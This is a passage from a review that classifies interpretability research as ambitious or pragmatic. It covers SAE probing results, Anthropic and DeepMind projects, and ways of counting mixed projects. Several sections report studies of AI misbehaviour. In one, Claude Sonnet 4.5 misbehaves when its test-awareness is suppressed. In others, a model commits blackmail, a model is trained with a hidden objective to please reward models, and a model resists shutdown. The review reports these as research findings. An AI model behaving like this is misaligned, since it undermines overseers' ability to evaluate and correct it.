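### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a practical task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability and on which SAEs could at least compete with simpler methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe built on a few clean concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

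They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test examples included jailbreaks absent from the training data and requests that only looked harmful, such as one to repeat a nasty text in capitals. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test examples. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the test examples. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

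The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction instead of the original activation. This probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that some of the information about harmful intent was in the error term.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. A feature for question marks separated the two groups of training prompts suspiciously well, and the team realised that only the harmless group contained questions. It removed giveaways like this before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. The team still cut back its SAE research and suggested that the field had over-invested in the technique. It was less sure why SAEs had done worse. They may have failed to learn the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of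 a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They concentrated on four conditions in which clean concepts ought to help: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Where they could, they simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options did not improve the final result. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without the option. There was no average improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either.

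Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or test data is unfamiliar, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. In one failure, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99) scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues could partly reproduce by comparing them with a weak baseline. When the SAE probes and the baselines both read only the last token (word or word fragment) of a prompt, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could read the whole prompt, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines could read it too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results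 for SAEs disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

These are strong results about probing, but Kantamneni and colleagues admit that probing is only a proxy for how useful SAEs are. They also say that even if researchers had a model's true features, those features might give probes only a mild advantage.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the failures came in tasks where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it (probing) or make the model express it (steering). There are many other ways to do both. A probe can read the original activation, which contains everything in the SAE's reconstruction and more, and a person who wants a chatbot to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can just ask it to. They expect SAEs to do better when nobody knows which concept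 to look for, because SAEs produce a long list of candidates without anyone specifying a concept in advance.

One of their examples is a study in which Movva and colleagues used SAE features to find out what makes people click on news headlines. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting of a language model or several other methods. In another, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the features.

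Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in monitoring. A researcher who uses an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protest get more clicks can then test it by labeling the headlines directly, without the feature, but a monitor that depends on the feature will be wrong whenever the feature is.

The distinction fits most of the published results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and they also note increasingly positive results on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues provide some evidence that SAEs are not especially good at discovery. They used SAE features to find flaws in two datasets, including many wrongly labelled sentences in a well-known grammar test, but then found the same flaws with ordinary probes. The headline study is better evidence for Peng and colleagues' view, because SAEs beat the alternatives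 in it. The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, calling SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery but recommending a purpose-built dataset for studying something specific.

A coder can't substitute this distinction for "ambitious" and "pragmatic". Discovering how a model plans a rhyme helps explain how the model works, so it is arguably ambitious. Discovering a hidden goal serves safety. Discovering what makes people click on headlines does neither, since it uses the SAE as a tool for social science rather than to explain the model.

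### Anthropic's work in 2026

Finding a feature does not show that it affects the model's output. In the May issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's informal research bulletin, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both seemed to represent the colour green. They found them using cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct the outputs of later layers. Suppressing one feature changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other did not change the answer, because that feature concerned colour codes used in programming.

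The researchers collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the model's answer. A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given the usual evidence, which is the texts on which each feature is strongest. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ten deliberately difficult groups are a small sample, but the first score suggests that a feature's label may not describe what the feature does. When the researchers applied the method to several features for "desperation", only one led Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail in a test scenario. Its connections had suggested acting on desperation and not just discussing it.

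In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" for characterising safety behaviours and tried to make them easier to use. An ordinary SAE produces features for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands. Der and colleagues averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test conversation, a chatbot wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 was 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

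A Claude judge preferred turn-averaged features to ordinary ones 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. Ordinary features were better for picking out the right turn from ten, with 95% accuracy against 74%, because they often preserve particular words. Anthropic mostly uses SAEs to find out what is going on in a transcript, while DeepMind tested them on a concept it had already chosen, so Anthropic's continued use of SAEs doesn't contradict DeepMind's negative results.

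### Seven papers under four rules

The table below codes seven of these papers under four rules, based on stated aim, reported metric, technique and later use.

- **Stated aim:** a paper is ambitious if it seeks the features that a model really uses, and pragmatic if it seeks a safety tool or tests whether a method is useful.
- **Metric:** ambitious if the main results measure the quality of a description, such as its accuracy or interpretability. Pragmatic if they measure success on a task that makes sense without any mention of interpretability, which was Smith and colleagues' own criterion.
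- **Technique:** every SAE paper is ambitious, because researchers developed SAEs for language models in order to break down whole activations.
- **Later use:** ambitious if people used the result to explain networks further, and pragmatic if they used it on a safety problem or to decide which safety methods to pursue.

| Paper | Stated aim | Metric | Technique | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
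| Cunningham and colleagues, finding features | Ambitious | Ambitious | Ambitious | Both |
| Ferrando and colleagues, known and unknown entities | Neither | Pragmatic | Ambitious | Pragmatic |
| Smith and colleagues, harmful intent | Pragmatic | Pragmatic | Ambitious | Pragmatic |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, 113 probing tasks | Both | Pragmatic | Ambitious | Pragmatic |
| Movva and colleagues, news headlines | Neither | Pragmatic | Ambitious | Pragmatic |
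| Der and colleagues, turn-averaged SAEs | Pragmatic | Ambitious | Ambitious | Too early |
| Delisle and Tan, misleading scores | Ambitious | Ambitious | Ambitious | Too early |

All seven papers count as ambitious when coded by technique, three when coded by metric, and two when coded by stated aim. None counts as solely ambitious when coded by later use. This section includes these papers because they show how the rules differ, so the totals don't generalize to SAE research as a whole.

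Smith and colleagues ran experiments very similar to those of Kantamneni and colleagues, but the two papers' stated aims put them in different columns. Smith and colleagues say that an imperfect understanding would be worthwhile if it let people do useful things. Kantamneni and colleagues start from the goal of understanding networks better and argue that a method that advances this goal should also help with real tasks. A coder who sorts papers by aim is therefore partly classifying their introductions. The classification also depends on the unit being coded. The previous section's table listed DeepMind's tests of SAEs as having an ambitious goal because it was based on the programme they belonged to, whereas this one is based only on the write-up.

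The paper by Der and colleagues changes category for almost the opposite reason. They want to make safety audits easier, but they measured how well features describe a turn of conversation and didn't test whether auditors caught more problems. Coding by metric classifies their paper as ambitious, which misrepresents its purpose but correctly reflects its lack of a proxy task.

The headline study has the least to do with either label. Under the technique rule, it is ambitious only because it contains an SAE. Under the metric rule, it is pragmatic because finding out what attracts clicks makes sense without mentioning interpretability, although the task has nothing to do with safety. Under the later-use rule, it is pragmatic because, as Peng and colleagues report, Movva and others went on to use SAEs to examine the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They found that raters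 often preferred toxic responses, which is clearly relevant to safety. Under the stated-aim rule, the study is "neither", and without that category a coder would have to invent a connection.

Classifying papers by their later use is also the only rule that a coder can't apply on the day a paper appears, and the classification can change afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues' paper contributed both to attempts to trace whole circuits and to Anthropic's safety work, and a coder in 2023 could not have known about either.

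Coding by technique is the easiest rule to apply and the least informative. Two coders would hardly ever disagree about whether a paper used an SAE, but if they adopted DeepMind's footnote as their rule, every SAE paper would move out of the ambitious category at once. Coding by stated aim and by metric at least captures differences between papers. Reporting the two separately would show that Der and colleagues had a pragmatic aim but had not yet tested it on a task, which a single label would hide.

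## Projects, people and grants that serve both aims

Interpretability research that doesn't center on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also have mixed aims. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its auditing game and its circuit tracing, all from 2025, are about as hard to classify as SAE research, although SAEs were at most one tool among several in each project.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

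The experiment that raised Sonnet 4.5's measured misbehaviour from 0% to roughly 8% was part of a larger audit. Anthropic began by comparing an early version of the model with the finished one, to find out what later training had changed inside it. On alignment tests, the ten features whose activity had risen most included ones for fake, suspicious or fictional content.

The researchers then chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested, ten of them SAE features and four derived from pairs of contrasting prompts. They suppressed these directions one at a time while the model worked through 100 invented scenarios that offered temptations, such as a chance to delete incriminating files. Without steering, the model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. The misbehaviour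 rate rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. Suppressing ten random SAE features with the same force produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model.

The 8% figure is therefore the top of a range, on one set of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. Steering Sonnet 4.5 produced misbehaviour in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of the scenarios about financial crime.

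The work could be classified as "pragmatic" because the team got a usable answer before a release without knowing how the effect worked. Anthropic calls it "applied interpretability".

The rest of the audit offers reasons to call it "ambitious". The team asked how the model works, specifically whether awareness that it does not voice affects its behaviour. They checked whether the suspect features also predicted misbehaviour without steering, and found that they did, but only weakly. They also considered whether their directions might have confused test-awareness with ethical restraint. Still, Anthropic left the mechanism to future research on circuits, so by Gao's definition the audit is at best a first step. "Pragmatic" is the better label for the whole audit, though a coder who saw only the comparison of the two versions might reasonably choose "ambitious".

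### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, without access to its internals or training data, and did not find the objective.

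Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the study under pragmatic interpretability, which fits its use as a proxy task.

But the game also rewards what ambitious researchers want. The players have to explain why a model behaves as it does, and someone who had fully reverse-engineered the model would presumably win. An ambitious researcher could use the game to test whether a new method's explanations are any good. However, a team can win while understanding very little of the model, which weakens this argument. The label may depend on whether the coder is classifying the game, which is a proxy task, or the methods people use in it, some of which began as attempts at full understanding.

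### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is the most ambitious of the three. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a "replacement model" in which interpretable features do the work of some of the original model's neurons. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, the relative of the SAE described earlier, to reproduce the output of the layers that process each token separately. For any one prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features activated which others. The method treats some parts of the computation as fixed, so that each feature's input is a simple sum:

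input to a feature = sum over earlier features of (activation × connection weight)

The full graphs can have millions of connections, and the researchers keep only those that most affect the answer. Because the graphs describe the replacement model rather than the original, the researchers test them by changing features in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects appear.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model output "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate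 step.

The method has large gaps. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of prompts, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest ones. Adding the errors back in makes the two agree exactly on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret the errors. On one disguised request for malware, errors made up nearly all of the relevant part of the graph. The method also takes attention, which moves information between tokens, as given. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model picking out the option marked as correct, but not how it had identified that option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later extended the graphs to cover attention. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the original method gave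 them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

These failures don't count against the label "ambitious", since the stated goal is to "reverse engineer" models and the main scores measure how much of the computation the graphs capture. The best argument for "pragmatic" is that Lindsey and colleagues say, in the same sentence as that goal, that they want to understand models partly to "assess their fitness for purpose". They also studied a model that Anthropic was selling, and report that the graphs can sometimes expose worrying reasoning that its answers do not. But they did not measure whether the graphs helped catch more problems than a simpler method would. A coder should probably record safety as a secondary aim.

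### Interpretability researchers who edit prompts

Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, is clearly pragmatic if it is interpretability at all. It gives the detailed results of the experiment with Gemini and the maths problems. The team ran 1,000 trials of each version below and counted the model as compliant only if it obeyed the shutdown instruction immediately.

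| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions say a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

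The 7% is less alarming than it looks, because many of the other responses were fairly innocent, such as trying to submit the answers early. When the model failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a wish to survive.

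A commenter objected that the model might still have reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task, but given more weight to an explicit order. Another participant replied that such reasoning about a single task is no evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. Editing prompts can't easily settle this dispute over mechanism, since both accounts predict that the model will obey a clearer order. That is a fair reason to want to look inside the model, but it concerns the depth of the explanation. The researchers did form and test a hypothesis about why the model behaved as it did.

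A harder problem for the count is that other people do the same kind of work without calling it interpretability. Palisade Research, which first reported the behaviour, also tried making the instructions clearer and moving them. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which the wording and position of the instruction again mattered. If explaining behaviour is enough to make DeepMind's study interpretability, these experiments have a good claim to be included too, as does much other research on how language models behave. A coder who included only DeepMind's study would be classifying research by who did it.

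A count of how interpretability researchers spend their time should include the shutdown study, because it took some of their time, but a count of all interpretability research, whoever does it, should include all such studies or none. It seems best to leave them out of the main total and report them separately, because they may outnumber everything else.

### Papers, people and teams

The unit of counting matters even when everyone agrees about the projects. Papers are a convenient unit because each usually has one stated aim, but not all the work appears in papers. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, takes up about 27 pages of a much longer document about the model's safety, so a coder who searches for interpretability papers may miss it.

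Projects are a better unit, and the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* gives a usable definition of one as a set of activities organised and managed for a specific purpose. The 2002 edition says that statisticians may have to subdivide some projects before they can classify them as basic or applied. The Sonnet audit could be divided into the comparison of model versions and the steering. But this would turn one project into two, giving the audit extra weight unless coders measured the time spent on each part.

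People are even harder to classify than projects. Jack Lindsey's work in 2025 doesn't fit a single label. He led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, contributed to the auditing game and led the team that steered Sonnet 4.5. The Shallow Review lists Dario Amodei among the people associated with pragmatic interpretability, despite his goal of an MRI scan for AI.

Surveys of academics suggest that combining basic and applied research is normal. Gulbrandsen and Kyvik (2010), in *Are the concepts basic research, applied research and experimental development still useful?*, used two surveys of staff at Norwegian universities and found that most could describe their work in the official categories, but that most did a complex mix of them. *The relationship between basic and applied research in universities* (Bentley, Gulbrandsen and Kyvik, 2015) reports that about 90% of the Norwegian academics did some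 basic research, but slightly less than half called their research "very much" basic, the highest point on a five-point scale. The share of basic researchers is therefore either about 90% or under half, depending on how much basic research is required to count as one. The 2015 paper's own data, from 15 countries, also showed that most academics combined basic and applied research.

If interpretability researchers are similar, "both" would probably be the most common answer in a survey that offered it. A survey that asked how they divide their working time between the two aims would be more useful, though they may not remember accurately and can spend the same hour on both.

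Classifying whole teams by their missions would miss this mixture. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode worked together to reproduce and extend circuit tracing, and labelling all of DeepMind "pragmatic" would misclassify its part in that work. Classifying Anthropic's three projects by its 2025 mission would make them all ambitious, but classifying them individually makes one ambitious and two mainly pragmatic.

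### A funder's own categories

Unlike a paper or a team, a grant has a written purpose before the work begins. Open Philanthropy (2025), now Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas in its call for technical safety research. It starred the areas it most wanted to fund, put a dagger beside those for which it set a high bar, and gave each area its own eligibility criteria.

Some areas, such as activation monitoring and toy models for interpretability, are recognisably part of the field, while others include work both inside and outside it. One starred area, on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, includes projects that alter parts of a prompt to find what triggers apparently deceptive behaviour. DeepMind's shutdown study would fit there even if it were not described as interpretability. Another starred area covers models deliberately built to misbehave, which researchers use to test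 methods for catching or correcting them. The auditing game has much in common with this work.

Grants with practical aims can also support work that might interest an ambitious researcher. In its research area on alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy sought better ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour. Some existing methods search a model's activations for harmful patterns, but they can find patterns that no real prompt would produce. To keep the search realistic, the funder suggested studying the statistics of real activations, including which features tend to occur together. A paper on those statistics could look like basic science, but the grant would still be for making models safer, and a project had to improve a single model's worst-case behaviour to be eligible.

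Control evaluations, also starred, test whether a team could stop a model that was trying to sabotage its work. Such a project doesn't have to explain anything about the model, so an interpretability count would normally exclude it, but would include it if the team used probes to catch the sabotage. A coder can't tell from the funder's area whether a project used probes.

A project's results may not match its purpose either. Open Philanthropy wanted the jailbreak projects to find competent, goal-directed violations, not misunderstandings. A proposal to investigate shutdown resistance as possible self-preservation could have met that condition, but DeepMind's researchers concluded that the model had been unsure what its instructions meant. The grant would have produced a useful result, but someone classifying the project from the final paper would describe a different kind of project from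 the one in the grant record.

### Four ways to count mixed projects

Suppose a field has ten projects of equal size. Three are purely ambitious, two are purely pragmatic, and five are both. The coders agree on this and only have to decide how to count the five that are both.

| Rule for the five mixed projects | Ambitious | Pragmatic | Pragmatic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all as ambitious | 8 | 2 | 20% |
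| Count them all as pragmatic | 3 | 7 | 70% |
| Split each one evenly | 5.5 | 4.5 | 45% |
| Count each one in both columns | 8 | 7 | 47% (7 of 15) |

A forced choice can give any figure from 20% to 70%. This 50-point range equals the share of projects that are mixed, so a forced choice works well only when few projects are mixed. In practice, a coder would probably label each project separately and get a figure between those extremes.

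The other two rules give almost the same answer, but their agreement is little evidence that it is right, because both treat the mixed projects as neutral. The three purely ambitious projects and the two purely pragmatic ones therefore determine which aim has the larger share. Counting the mixed projects twice pulls the result closer to 50%. The pragmatic share would be 30% if the mixed projects spent 80% of their effort on the ambitious aim, and 60% if they spent 80% on the pragmatic one.

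The best rule for counting mixed projects depends on the question. Somebody who wants to know how many projects might help with a safety problem can count the mixed ones in full, which gives seven out of ten. (The same method gives eight ambitious projects, because the mixed ones count towards both totals.) Somebody adding up money can't count mixed projects in full, because the total would exceed what funders had spent. They need to divide each mixed project's budget between the two aims, preferably using evidence about where the money went. A count for general use should report three ambitious, two pragmatic and five mixed, since readers can work out the other figures from those.

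### What happened with climate aid

Aid agencies have also had to classify projects that serve more than one aim, with much more money at stake. A new water system may help a town cope with drought, even if the agency paid for it mainly to improve health. Since 1998, OECD donors have used "Rio markers" to score each project for its environmental aims. *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) explains the scores. A project gets 2 if the aim is "principal", meaning that the donor would not have funded the project without it. It gets 1 if the aim is "significant", meaning that the project has another main purpose but the donor designed or adjusted it to serve this aim too, and 0 otherwise.

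Scoring each interpretability project separately on full understanding and on solving safety problems would be better than giving it a single label. Circuit tracing would score 2 for understanding and 1 for safety. The Sonnet audit would score 2 for safety and perhaps 1 for understanding, and the shutdown study would score 2 for safety and 0 for understanding.

The scores cause problems when people turn them into totals. Each marker applies to the whole cost of a project even if only one component serves the aim, and a project can score 2 on several markers at once. Donors can therefore count the same money two, three or even four times towards different promises. To correct for this, many count only a fraction of the money for "significant" projects, but the fraction varies by country from 0 to 100%. In the invented field of ten, suppose the five mixed projects all had pragmatic work as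 a "significant" aim. The pragmatic share would be 20% with a fraction of zero, 45% with a half and 70% with 100%. The scores are more informative than a forced choice, but totals based on them can still vary across the same range.

Donors also applied the markers badly. *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa 2010; journal version 2011) rechecked donors' climate labels using keyword searches and hand coding. The projects donors had marked as climate-relevant included a Belgian festival of love films, earthquake safety and the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Of 10,414 marked projects, 4,321 (41%) were clearly relevant and 3,226 (31%) clearly were not. The descriptions of the other 2,867 were too thin to judge. The study's figure of just under 60% for wrongly marked projects includes these unclear cases, so the share shown to be wrong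 is about half that.

The size of the error also depended on how climate projects were defined. At the time, the climate marker officially covered only mitigation (reducing or absorbing greenhouse gases), but many donors also used it for adaptation to a changing climate. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 6,052 mitigation projects in the whole database, far fewer than the donors had marked. When they included adaptation, they found 16,559 relevant projects, far more than the donors had marked, because 12,238 of them had no marker. Counts of interpretability research similarly depend on whether the definition includes work that does not use a model's internals.

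The OECD replied that a project can be relevant without containing the expected keywords, that donors may have seen fuller descriptions than the public, and that a $100 million project should not count the same as one costing a few thousand dollars. These are reasonable objections to the recoding, and they all apply to classifying interpretability research from abstracts too. But they don't show that the donors' labels were accurate. Weikmans and colleagues re-examined all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation in 2012, after the OECD had introduced a separate marker for it, and judged the data "almost entirely unreliable". They blamed the lack of independent checking.

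The OECD's own review of adaptation projects from 2010 and 2011 found that project descriptions generally supported donors' claims that adaptation was the principal aim, but seldom mentioned adaptation explicitly when donors called it a "significant" aim. People classifying interpretability papers can expect the same difficulty with secondary aims, since the only evidence of a paper's safety purpose may be a sentence in its introduction.

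## Labels that change while the work stays the same

Official figures for climate adaptation aid began the year the OECD gave adaptation its own marker, although donors had been paying for flood defences long before. A yearly count of pragmatic interpretability can likewise rise without any change in the portfolio, if researchers describe the same work in new words or whoever keeps the categories redraws them. It can also rise because researchers start doing different work, which does change the portfolio.

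In practice, researchers often relabel their work and propose a wider scope for the field at the same time. The Google DeepMind team did both in the post announcing its change of direction.

### When did DeepMind's team change?

The DeepMind team did change its work. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, cut that research back in 2025, and announced on 1 December 2025 that it had pivoted "over the past year". These statements are consistent, but a coder can't use them to date the team's move from "ambitious" to "pragmatic".

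The team's shift from ambitious to pragmatic work could be dated as early as the middle of 2024. Nanda said that the team then stopped asking whether it was on track to break a model down completely into interpretable parts, and started asking what people could do with SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* puts the unproductive period slightly earlier, in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper on SAEs from October 2023. On either account, the researchers kept studying SAEs but changed how they judged them, whereas the 2025 decision changed what they studied. By July 2025, months before that decision was announced, Nanda was telling an interviewer that he no longer hoped for full reverse-engineering.

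The table below shows how much the choice of date matters. For simplicity, it counts the announcement's eight named authors as full-time members of the team throughout 2024 and 2025.

| When the coder moves the team | Pragmatic FTEs, 2024 | Pragmatic FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024, when the team's question changed | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 December 2024, a year before the announcement | 0.7 | 8.0 |
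| 1 April 2025, an assumed date for the cut in SAE research | 0 | 6.0 |
| Gradually, between 1 December 2024 and 1 December 2025 | Under 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 December 2025, the announcement | 0 | 0.7 |

These eight people did the same work in every row, yet the 2025 figure ranges from 0.7 to 8, a large difference in a category that the Shallow Review puts at 30 to 60 FTEs. The year of fastest growth also changes between rows. If the coder applies the new label from the announcement date, nearly all the growth appears in 2026, when the team may have changed nothing. A survey that counts people on a single day can only record zero or eight.

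The best date for reclassifying the team depends on how the codebook classifies research. A coder who goes by how the team tests its work should reclassify it in mid-2024, and one who goes by what the team studies should do so in 2025. A coder who relies on mission statements would use the announcement date, which is right only for counting how teams describe themselves.

### Projects that change class along the way

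Classifying each project separately avoids reclassifying a whole team's work at once, but a single project can still change class. This can happen in exploratory projects because the DeepMind team allows researchers to fit the proxy task to what they have found.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin did this in a MATS project that the team supervised. To find out what a model learns when it is trained to reason, they compared a reasoning model's token-by-token predictions with those of an ordinary base model. The predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could backtrack reasonably well. They guessed that the base model was already able to backtrack but not to determine when it should. To test this, they built a hybrid in which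 the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally triggered backtracking through a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team describes the hybrid as a "post-hoc" proxy task. The project began with a question about how reasoning models work but no task, so someone classifying it then might have chosen "neither" or "ambitious". The results include a measurable task, so someone classifying the project from them could choose "pragmatic".

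Other projects keep the same class throughout. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang began with a proxy task, which was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in every training example, without changing the data. Several methods failed and they switched datasets, but they kept the same task.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people at the time, is harder to classify. The DeepMind researchers credit it with "great pragmatic interpretability work", but they also report that Lindsey is wary of focusing too much on objective tasks, which he finds useful mainly as a final check and not particularly helpful during the research.

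One of his MATS projects, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then noticed that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent this character. They arrived at objective tasks only after that, such as testing whether keeping activations high along that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with proxy tasks.

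A codebook that counts research as pragmatic only if a proxy task guided it would exclude much of the work of a team that DeepMind's researchers admire for its pragmatism. Requiring only a final check would include that work, along with any other curiosity-driven project that ends with a good enough test.

Counting only finished papers can understate how much time researchers spend following their curiosity. The DeepMind team advises researchers to move on if they can't find a proxy task after a genuine effort. If researchers follow this advice, successful explorations will be counted as pragmatic papers, and abandoned ones may not be counted at all.

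### "Mechanistic" as a method and as a membership

The word "mechanistic" has had more time to change meaning than "pragmatic" has. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image models with colleagues at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of the term, two technical and two cultural. The table applies each sense to two imaginary papers: a causal study of a circuit by people outside the mechanistic interpretability community, and a study by people inside it that only edits prompts.

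| Sense | What it covers | Outsiders' circuit study | Insiders' prompt study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Any AI interpretability research | Yes | Yes |

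The cultural senses exist because two communities came to study the same models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing the internals of language models since about 2016, and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. They used probes, studied single neurons, mapped attention, and debated whether a model used the information that its internals correlated with. Olah's circuits programme moved from images to language in 2021. Many of the people it attracted came from AI safety and had little contact with the NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that these newcomers often reinvented the NLP community's methods and rediscovered its findings.

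They also argue that the field's money and social rewards now encourage NLP researchers to call their own work mechanistic. Each paper labeled this way adds one to a count based on authors' descriptions, even if the same researcher might have run the experiment in 2018.

To separate the communities in their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe counted a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors had entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability or alignment community, and as NLP if the authors had close ties to interpretability research at the Association for Computational Linguistics. This rule is sensible for a history of communities, but coders who use it to count research need to know the authors' backgrounds, so the names can't be hidden from them to reduce bias.

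Researchers could also come to use "pragmatic" to signal membership in a group. The DeepMind team's post is partly an appeal for people "to join us", and researchers who agree with it may start to use the word for whatever they do next. A coder can guard against this by asking whether a paper would get the same label if a different lab had written it.

### Redrawn boundaries

Others have recently defined the field more narrowly or more broadly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a strict definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which a valid mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a continuous causal chain and make testable predictions. A probe that detects deception only by correlation would not meet this definition, however well it worked.

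*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats some work from the 1980s and 1990s as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, including Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 study of how networks learn to represent concepts. A count that did the same would include work done more than thirty years before anyone used the term.

Their survey also divides current research into six orientations: pragmatic interpretability, ambitious interpretability, how models learn, the causes of their behaviour over time, models that interpret themselves, and automated interpretability. If a survey used only the first two labels in 2025 and all six in 2026, a study of how circuits form during training might move from "ambitious" to "developmental", and ambitious research would seem to have declined.

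Definitions also differ on whether interpretability includes its applications. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, criticises people who define it as analysis alone, because its best techniques can often improve models directly. He warns that such a narrow definition can affect how people see and fund the field. It would also bias a portfolio count, because a project would stop counting as interpretability once someone used its findings.

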